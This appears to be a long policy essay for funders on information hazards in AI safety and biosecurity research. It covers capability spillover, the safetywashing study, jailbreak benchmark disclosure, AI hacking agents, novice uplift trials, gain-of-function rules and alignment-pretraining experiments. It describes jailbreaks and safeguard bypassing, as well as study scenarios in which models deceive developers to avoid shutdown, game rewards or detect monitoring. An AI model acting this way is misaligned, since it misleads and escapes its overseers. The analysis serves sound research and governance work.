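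They mainly judged a finding by how easily it would advance alignment compared with capabilities. They thought general insights into how neural networks work were the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. Methods for detecting what a model represents seemed safer to them, and another example of a known mechanism seemed safer still. They advised being cautious by default and asking a more senior researcher when in doubt. They thought beginners should not worry much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

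They also proposed choosing a paper's audience according to its risk. Authors can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference. Each option reaches more people who mainly want to improve capabilities than the one before. The first two are not very secure, since a private draft can leak and a forum post can spread widely.

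Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) already kept much of its research private, argued that interpretability researchers should be ready to stop publishing when their work starts to produce serious capability improvements. He supported interpretability, wanted the field to grow, and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements first. He wanted a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also said that anyone who wants AI research kept private should worry about open capabilities research long before interpretability.

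Hendrycks answered this kind of worry by saying he could not name a case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate. Chan likewise wrote, in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that researchers had credited interpretability for improvements in several papers, but as far as he knew none of those improvements had reached the best models. Potts's image classifier from 2013 looks like an exception, but it is old enough that someone who doubts that interpretability research makes AI more capable could fairly call it irrelevant to today's much larger models.

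Chan himself thought the record was weak evidence. Few ideas for improving AI, whatever their source, still help when companies train larger models, so each failure is unsurprising, while one success could have a very large effect. He and Hobbhahn made the same point about individual researchers, who might publish five minor findings safely and wrongly conclude that a major one would be safe too. Interpretability may have improved capabilities so little because it doesn't yet explain much, in which case it hasn't done much for safety either. Hobbhahn and Chan expected its effects on capabilities and safety to grow together.

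One commenter on the H3 post argued that even an insight equally useful to safety and capabilities research would mostly advance capabilities, because more people work on them and the problems are easier. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve a model adds little if there are already many, whereas a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could be extremely valuable. By that reasoning, a funder should judge a finding's effect by what each group would have done without it, rather than by how many people use it.

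Secrecy would also slow interpretability itself. Supporters of publication argue that the field's most useful products may be software tools, which get better when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small improvements. One supporter would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner with everyone able to look inside their models than six months later with nobody able to. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, added that barriers to sharing would slow the growth of a field that badly needs more people.

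The most practical advice for funders in this debate came from people who wanted to weigh the risks before research was done rather than at publication. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, and Nanda largely agreed. A commenter on the H3 post recommended projects aimed at something directly relevant to safety, such as how a model represents its values, over attempts to understand whole systems. Narrow projects seem less likely to help someone build a better model, but a funder that supported only those would probably get fewer unexpected findings and could miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

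### What the safetywashing study measured

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group led from the Center for AI Safety, tried to replace arguments like these with measurements. In *Safetywashing*, they asked whether common tests of AI safety measure anything different from general capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. A statistical method called principal component analysis combined these into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then compared each model's position on this score with its position on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that the order is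 reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour:

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally right (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI (GPQA) | 0.78 |
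| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding flattery (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests had high correlations with model capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. More capable models did worse on flattery and weapons knowledge, so those problems seemed likely to get worse without deliberate work. The choice of measure could matter more than the subject being measured. For example, the Brier score and the calibration error in the table both measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error had one of 0.20.

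This happens because the Brier score adds together two quantities:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

In the simple case, a model always reports the same confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports only 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model is less well calibrated but scores much better because it is more accurate.

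These results are only indirect evidence about spillover. Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models score better on safety tests, whereas spillover is the effect of safety research on capability. The two can correlate highly without any spillover. If larger models know more facts, for example, they will do better on TruthfulQA whether or not anyone studies truthfulness. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either, because a method could improve a model's resistance to attacks and also make it more useful in some other way. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests.

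The study is most useful to funders for estimating what would happen without a grant. If scores on a test rise with every larger model, a grant to raise them probably makes the improvement happen only slightly sooner. Ren and colleagues also warned that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. A reviewer can check for this by asking an applicant to show that a method improves safety in a model of fixed size, without a similar gain on general tests.

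Later work supports the finding that results depend heavily on the measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four newer safety tests on up to 22 models. The tests were designed for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. In one, R-Judge, models have to spot dangerous behaviour in records of what AI systems did. Models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to dangerous and harmless records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a standard test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records they correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

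That last figure was 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models, which shows that small samples can mislead. Similarly, clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. The 2024 study's use of 26 models makes such accidents somewhat less likely, but many of the models came from the same few families, so they were not 26 independent pieces of evidence.

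Wang and colleagues did not repeat the original study, and *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is not an independent check because it reused the original study's data and code for nine safety tests. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact correlations were measured on models that are now more than two years old.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a threshold. The aim is sensible, but Ren and colleagues' method measures how scores on a test correlate with capability across many models, not how a project does. A proposal has no results to measure yet, and an applicant could choose a test with a low correlation while doing work that also improves capabilities. The rule might also exclude good research on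 a problem that lessens as models get larger.

### Outside research and the companies' own

Christiano estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored ordinary spillover into capabilities, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. He thought that even adding a tenth more people to capabilities research would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and depend on limited computing power.

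Over ten years, a 1% speedup would bring powerful AI forward by about five weeks, in exchange for a decade of safety research from a tenth of the field. If the effect is proportional to size, a group with 1% of all AI researchers would bring it forward by less than two days in five years, and most groups that depend on grants are far smaller than that. These are rough guesses by someone defending his own kind of work, and they describe typical research. Hobbhahn and Chan worried about the unusual case, where a single insight could matter more than all the rest.

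AI companies run much larger research programmes than the outside groups that funders support, so they may soon discover a useful idea themselves. Most outside research therefore advances capabilities only slightly. Its safety benefit is smaller too, but mainly when companies have a commercial reason to do the same research, such as making assistants follow instructions. Outside money probably adds more when it pays for work that companies would neglect. However, a safety method does little good until companies adopt it, and they are most likely to adopt one that also improves their products. A funder that rejects any research that might advance capabilities may therefore end up with research that nobody uses.

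Both main cases came from AI companies or organisations that became companies. OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, and Anthropic published the work on induction heads. They are therefore poor evidence of how often companies adopt methods from small grant-funded groups. The second case does show that a charitable funder could have refused every interpretability proposal it received without preventing H3.

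Companies publish less of their research than they used to, so a funder often can't tell whether they already know an idea. If the leading company discovered an idea a year ago and kept it secret, an outside group that publishes it now helps only the leader's rivals, who catch up. Powerful AI may arrive no sooner, but the race becomes closer, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that a closer race takes people away from safety work. The funder might find out whether the idea is new by asking the leader in confidence, but the company has commercial reasons not to answer.

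Some people would deal with this by making companies much more open, the opposite of Soares's advice. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that if everyone could see every AI researcher's experiments, governments could set and enforce AI rules much more easily. *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes something similar, mainly to improve decisions by governments and companies, and also to make it harder for either to abuse power. Outside safety researchers would know what had already been tried, and a funder could estimate A much better. But every company would also learn its rivals' methods immediately. Unless something else limited how fast companies could build, this would cause far more spillover than any safety grant.

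AI systems that do research themselves could change these estimates again. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests they could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but safety may gain less because it is harder to measure. Publication becomes riskier if a company with such systems can turn a published insight into a better model within days, though it also matters less if the company could soon have found the insight on its own. Grants for general research tools may pose the greater risk, since a system that can run safety experiments without supervision can probably run capability experiments as well.

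## AI findings that people could misuse or that models could absorb

Some safety results can help people who mean harm, as some findings in biology and computer security can, in addition to making AI more capable. For example, a paper on how a model's safeguards fail may help an attacker get past them. AI research also carries a risk that other fields don't have, because language models learn from published text, including text about AI. If models pick up bad behaviour from papers and stories about AI behaving badly, publishing a warning about a behaviour could make models more likely to show it.

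### Weaknesses, tests and released models

The most familiar hazard of this kind is a report of a model's weaknesses. Many of these reports concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI system produce something it would normally refuse to. A test of dangerous capability can also help an attacker, who can learn from a high score which system to use and for what, even if the paper contains no instructions. A released model or dataset may help even more, since it can be a working tool that an attacker would otherwise have to build.

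Researchers release many AI tools for biology for good reasons. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a reported flaw by changing the model or blocking certain requests, and the change reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a safer version later but can't alter the copies people already have. Coordinated disclosure would therefore give the developer time to improve the next model, but it would not stop people from misusing copies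 they had already downloaded.

Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may still do little harm. Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove the safeguards from these models, so a published jailbreak mainly helps those who don't know how to do that. Publication would matter more if the jailbreak also worked on a more capable closed model, although the company running that model could at least respond.

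Maple, Yucel and colleagues had to decide how much to publish about the eight open-weight models they tested for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). They sent each model 264 requests covering 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, with the largest increases for violent crime and for weapons that kill indiscriminately.

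Their paper recommends weighing how severe a weakness is, whether the attack works on other systems, how easily people could use it on a large scale, whether anyone can patch it, and what could follow from its use. For each kind of harm, the team also considered whether the damage was reversible, whether the content had any lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers mainly lacked information or materials.

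The team treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. This gives little weight to the likelihood of that harm, so the team will withhold more than it would under the earlier formula. Withholding more is easier to defend for weapons than for defamation, which the benchmark also covers.

Maple and colleagues published an overall grade for each model and an average result across the models for each kind of harm. They withheld the attack prompts, the code that produced them, and the figures showing which model was weakest on which harm. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the evidence under controlled conditions. Some of this secrecy has a purpose unrelated to misuse, since developers who had the prompts could train their models to pass the test.

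Withholding the detailed figures also kept useful information from defenders. Child-safety experts advised that separate results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such exploitation. The team expects to publish these results once it can give margins of error. It could not do so this time, partly because the automated judge that scored the responses still made too many mistakes. This was a good reason to wait, because an inaccurate figure could direct people to the wrong model while still publicising the weakness.

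### What 54 papers on AI hacking agents reported

MLCommons put unusual effort into its decision. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined how researchers handle the same problem when they build AI agents that autonomously attack computer systems. Security teams use such agents to find flaws in their own networks, but anyone who obtains one can use it to attack someone else's.

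Happe and Cito collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. They found 35 through a database search and 19 among papers that cited two early works in the field. They included only papers whose main contribution was a working agent, and left out benchmarks and tests of capability. They scored each paper on 11 points, such as whether it mentioned misuse, whether the authors had released their code, and whether they advised defenders. They drew these points from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences.

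For most points, a paper could address the matter explicitly, partly, or not at all. Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two language models also scored the papers using the same instructions, and Happe and Cito both reviewed every disagreement.

They found that 31 of the papers (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, which meant disclosing a flaw to the people who could fix it, restricting access to the code for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Only 7 of the 31 papers that recognised the danger reported any of these. By contrast, 91% of all the papers described precautions to keep the agent from causing damage during the experiment, such as running it in an isolated network.

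Half of the papers released either the agent's code or the prompts that directed its attacks. Nine described bypassing a language model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. Telling the developer would have taken very little effort, and the developer might have been able to respond.

The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as a countermeasure. Including general security advice raises the 15% to 33%. Another 43% of the papers did not mention whether the code was available, and in some cases the researchers may have kept it private because they feared misuse. On a very generous reading, Happe and Cito counted all of these as countermeasures and any laboratory precaution as recognition of the danger. By that count, 96% of the papers recognised the danger and 70% had countermeasures.

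The study covers only what researchers wrote down. A researcher may have warned a developer privately without mentioning it in the paper, and Happe and Cito call an omission a gap in reporting, not misconduct. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so they can't show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito suspect the rules will lengthen ethics sections without adding many countermeasures, because researchers can meet most of the requirements by discussing the harm. The study also gives no evidence on whether anyone has misused the agents. Its results may not apply to AI safety research more broadly, because it excluded the capability tests that safety funders often support.

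### How hazards limit the evidence on weapons

Researchers should not ask people to try making biological weapons with AI, even though that would be the best test of whether AI helps. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers who run or publish a study that too closely resembles real weapons development may break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, and companies sometimes withhold their own test results. Researchers therefore rely on the harmless proxy tasks described earlier.

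The largest laboratory trial so far took this approach. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in.

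Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. This is no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' chances of success to about a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6.

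The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When the team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. The team's best estimate, from a statistical model combining the tasks, is that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely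 than none.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. People with more practice using AI might have benefited more. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

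AI seems to help novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, contrasts the laboratory trial with the study of computer-based biology tasks described earlier, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both findings can be true because answering a hard question is different from keeping cells alive for weeks. Together they suggest that computer-based tests alone would overstate the danger from novices.

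Two newer studies tested planning without laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a model from the start, another used only ordinary public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it, which let the team separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The team confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons, although some plans written with it contained instructions as good as an expert's.

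Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to rebuild a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

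Using Kimi K3 as the baseline makes sense for a company deciding whether its own release would add to the danger. But if every company compares its model with the last one released, each release could look harmless while the total increase in danger became large. Also comparing each new model with the internet alone would reveal this.

Information hazards may also bias the published evidence. An advisory board weighed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial before authorising it. Its members included representatives of two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group. Such a review is sensible, but if boards approve reassuring results more readily than alarming ones, the published studies will make AI look safer than it is. Some alarming results are published, such as the large effect reported in the study of computer-based tasks. A funder could reduce the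 bias by requiring researchers to publish at least the main result of every trial, even if they withhold the details.

### Whether writing about bad AI makes AI worse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. These documents include novels about murderous computers and research papers about how an AI system might deceive its makers. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will behave the way those novels and papers led it to expect AIs to behave. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want from it.

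Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small models on text that differed mainly in its discussion of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

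The team then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in a set based on articles about AI safety. A second set, based on textbooks, had no matching documents and tested whether the effect spread to new situations. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

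| What the model read | Situations based on articles | Situations based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus invented stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus invented stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of bad AI do harm is fairly weak. The stories raised the rate of bad choices by 6 percentage points, to 51%, in situations they directly covered, and had no effect in others. Random choice would give 50%, so the model may have been choosing at random. Filtering discussion of AI out of the pretraining data had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI does make models worse. But the filter removed about 9% of the data, including science fiction and much harmless material, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from safety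 research.

By these figures, one more paper would make almost no difference. The invented stories of bad AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, as much text as 550,000 research papers of 10,000 tokens each. Tice and colleagues got larger effects in models before post-training by adding a tenth as much text near the end of pretraining, but that is still about 50,000 papers. Larger models might learn more from fewer documents, but this experiment did not test that.

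Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the article-based situations, compared with 9% for the one given text about good AI. Surprisingly, the model given extra stories of bad AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has already seen plenty of it. However, models given extra stories of bad AI only late in pretraining behaved worse after post-training.

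All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and the team trained each version only once because of the cost. A small model's choices between two options are limited evidence of what a capable model would do when working on its own for hours.

### Filtering, marking and adding better examples

Developers could filter worrying documents out of the training data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, this helped much less than adding examples of good behaviour, perhaps because the filtered data contained few examples of an AI facing a difficult choice. They think filtering may still be worthwhile for certain technical material. For example, a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help a later model work out when someone is watching. This risk seems a better reason for concern about safety papers than the general tone of writing about AI, because a single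 accurate description might be enough to help the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

Authors can make a document easier to filter out of training data by including an agreed string of characters that developers' software can look for. People who write test questions for AI already do this. Adding the string takes almost no effort and leaves the paper open to human readers, but it works only if developers filter out marked documents. It also fails when somebody summarises the paper without copying the string.

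Adding documents about well-behaved AI had the largest effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and lowered average scores on general ability tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such an effect can be fragile. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented charter for choosing trading ships, and then on examples in which following the charter also made the most money. When the charter and profit later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team changed 2% of the examples to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

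This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by training it on better text. It is also somewhat reassuring about the hazard. If a few later examples can cancel the effect of 190 million tokens about good conduct, they can probably cancel bad influences too, though Baines and colleagues did not test that. Their result is consistent with Tice and colleagues' finding that effects can last through post-training, since the influence of earlier text may survive when later training doesn't contradict it.

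Developers can also change how a model interprets bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Models that learned to do this then misbehaved in unrelated ways. When the researchers added documents that broke the link between reward hacking and being a bad AI, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The context in which a model reads about a failure may therefore matter as much as how often it does. However, Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI did not prevent a similar spread of bad behaviour.

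The developers who choose the training data control all of these remedies except marking. They can leave a paper out of that data without stopping people from reading it, but an author who withholds the paper also keeps it from the people trying to fix the problem.

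## How funders screen proposals in biology and in AI

Once a hazardous result exists, somebody has to decide whether to publish it. A funder can sometimes avoid that choice by examining the research plan first, but it has to know which plans need a closer look. Biology funders have written rules for identifying them. Some of the most detailed are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which came out on 20 July 2026 and replaced the 2024 policy.

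### A flu proposal under the US policy

Suppose a university team asks NIH to pay for a study of whether a bird flu virus could adapt to infect another kind of animal. The lead researcher must first decide whether this is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which federal agencies may not fund. A project meets the definition if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and also seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

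1. A biological agent becomes more harmful.
2. The agent gets past immunity, or a vaccine against it stops working.
3. The agent resists treatment or becomes harder to detect.
4. The agent becomes more stable or spreads more easily.
5. The agent infects different species or different parts of the body.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to the agent.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

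The government lists overwhelmed hospitals, lost farm trade and information hazards among the societal consequences, so a reviewer can consider what outsiders might learn from the work as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

The flu study could produce the fifth outcome, a change in which animals the virus infects. If the team intends to make that change and the consequences could be serious, NIH can't fund the study. If the change is only a possibility, the study counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH may fund it after further review. The researcher must answer in writing and consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones.

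If her answer is "potentially", she and a committee at her university weigh the risks and benefits before she applies. The committee needs at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and who have no conflict of interest. The university can have them sign confidentiality agreements. A designated university official also certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

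If NIH then wants to fund the study, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. These go to an independent review body, which serves the whole government and includes specialists in fields such as microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. Emergencies and work critical to national security can be reviewed in 30 days or less.

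The plan has to change the experiment so that no dangerous gain of function takes place, and promising a more secure laboratory isn't enough. The flu team, for example, might have to compare existing strains instead of making a new one. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are still supposed to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and drugs against its possible harm.

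After the award, the university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly gains a dangerous property, the researcher must stop immediately and tell NIH within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and may face other legal penalties.

Much still depends on the researcher's initial answer. The review body may randomly audit no more than 25% of the "no" answers each year, although agency staff also check the answers on every proposal they are considering funding. A researcher who is unsure must weigh the months of review and possible refusal that follow a "potentially" against the risk that a wrong "no" could cost her five years of funding.

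Experience with an earlier US system suggests that researchers and agencies may send too few projects for review. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article from a group critical of such research, reports government auditors' finding that NIH's institute for infectious diseases had referred only three projects in five years to the committee that gave them extra scrutiny. Few projects may have qualified, so the low number doesn't prove that dangerous ones escaped review. But the auditors also found no clear standard for when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", so nobody could tell whether the institute should have referred more.

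### Work outside the ban, and guidance still to come

The ban generally does not cover purely computational research, even if it uses software to design new forms of biological agents. It applies when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory, or when the computational work involves a foreign country or organisation on a government list. If the worry is information, this is a strange place to draw the line, because a design on a computer is purely information and anyone can copy the file. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but this monitoring places no duty on applicants.

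Privately funded work is also largely outside the ban, as it was under earlier US policies. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must look for dangerous projects funded by others and report them to their main federal funder every year. Institutions without that money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them could affect their chances of federal funding later. A company could still pay for work like the horsepox synthesis in its own laboratory, even though recreating an extinct agent is on the list.

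Much of the procedure depended on guidance that did not yet exist in July. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body, 120 days to give institutions guidance and 180 days, or until mid-January 2027, to finish their own rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, kept all work the agency had already identified as potentially dangerous on hold until its own requirements were ready.

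Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes for its researchers, includes NIH notices from as late as 16 November 2026 but no such requirements. It does include two related measures, a draft policy on laboratory safety that NIH published in August and a rule that, starting in July 2027, grantees must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. A funder can enforce the DNA rule without judging anyone's research plan. But the flu team couldn't tell from either measure whether its study could go ahead.

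### Complaints that the rules are vague or too broad

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the US health department's preparedness agency, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that vague wording would make it harder to tell what the government will support.

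A project that poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome gets no federal money, while one that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome can get money after review. The government says an outcome meets the weaker standard if relevant experts would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It never defines "substantial risk". If experts thought the flu virus in a study had a 5% chance of gaining a new host, one reviewer could cite the policy to ban the study and another could cite it to approve the study.

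Today's policy would have made somebody address the question, but the answer would have depended on who gave it. The mousepox researchers thought a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, so they might honestly have answered "no". The group that later called the result predictable would have answered differently.

The rules could also cover harmless work. The legal definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can cause disease in a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. A plant scientist who changes which crops a common mould can infect has therefore produced a listed outcome with a biological agent. Only the test of significant societal consequences keeps her project out of the review, and that test again depends on judgement.

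Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a more serious complaint, that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of such experiments, replied in the essay *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind. He challenged them to name one test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind had helped to develop.

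The challenge is fair, but the lack of examples doesn't prove that the new rules will do no damage. Researchers near the boundary don't know in advance whether reviewers will judge their work harmless or dangerous. Some will avoid the whole area, so the country would lose harmless studies as well as dangerous ones.

*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a September 2026 working paper from the research institute RAND, recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria for what counts as dangerous. RAND hopes that both human experts and AI systems could apply them. Clear criteria would help the flu team, but they would also make it easier for a less scrupulous applicant to describe a project so that it falls just outside them. AI reviewers would also need careful checking, because GPT-4.1 scored papers inconsistently for Sharma and colleagues.

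### A checklist for private funders

A foundation can turn down any proposal, so it mainly needs help spotting risky ones. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a voluntary procedure for this, *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*. NTI developed it with a group of funders who have committed to safer biology.

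The review starts once a proposal has made the shortlist on scientific merit. This saves work, but it also means that the scientific reviewers have already read any hazardous details. The funder first does a rapid screen, which picks out proposals that involve any of the following:

- a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- a change to a biological agent that could let it do large-scale harm
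- an agent whose ability to spread or cause severe disease is unknown

All other proposals go through only the usual checks. The flu study would go on to the detailed assessment, where NTI sets four requirements. The team must show that it would work safely and responsibly, that it has reduced the remaining risk, and that no safer research could serve the same public health purpose. It must also give adequate assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for distributing them fairly around the world.

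The last requirement is hard to meet. Researchers studying how flu viruses adapt could hardly promise more than that their work might help with vaccines in fifteen years. A funder that applied the requirement strictly would turn down most basic research on dangerous pathogens. NTI may intend this, but a funder should be aware of it before adopting the checklist.

NTI also suggests comparing the project with other uses of the same money. If a vaccine project would do as much for public health without the danger, the funder can pay for that instead, even though it would answer a different scientific question. This comparison is useful because researchers usually defend a risky experiment by saying that nothing else would answer their question.

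Information hazards are covered in less depth. One question in the detailed assessment is whether malicious people could repurpose the knowledge and methods. But most of the questions about the likelihood of harm concern accidents. Examples include whether the work creates infectious droplets and how experienced the safety staff are. None of these questions covers how soon another laboratory would get the same result, or who could use it. A funder would have to estimate those separately to do the calculation described earlier.

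In the final step, the funder checks the applicant's plans for reducing risk. If the applicant has no plan for handling sensitive results before publication, NTI advises the funder to help write one. The plan lists the sensitive data and who must approve their release. The applicant also needs a plan to pause work and tell the funder if something unexpectedly dangerous turns up. Lewis and colleagues recommended this kind of early agreement after public disputes over finished papers, such as those on H5N1.

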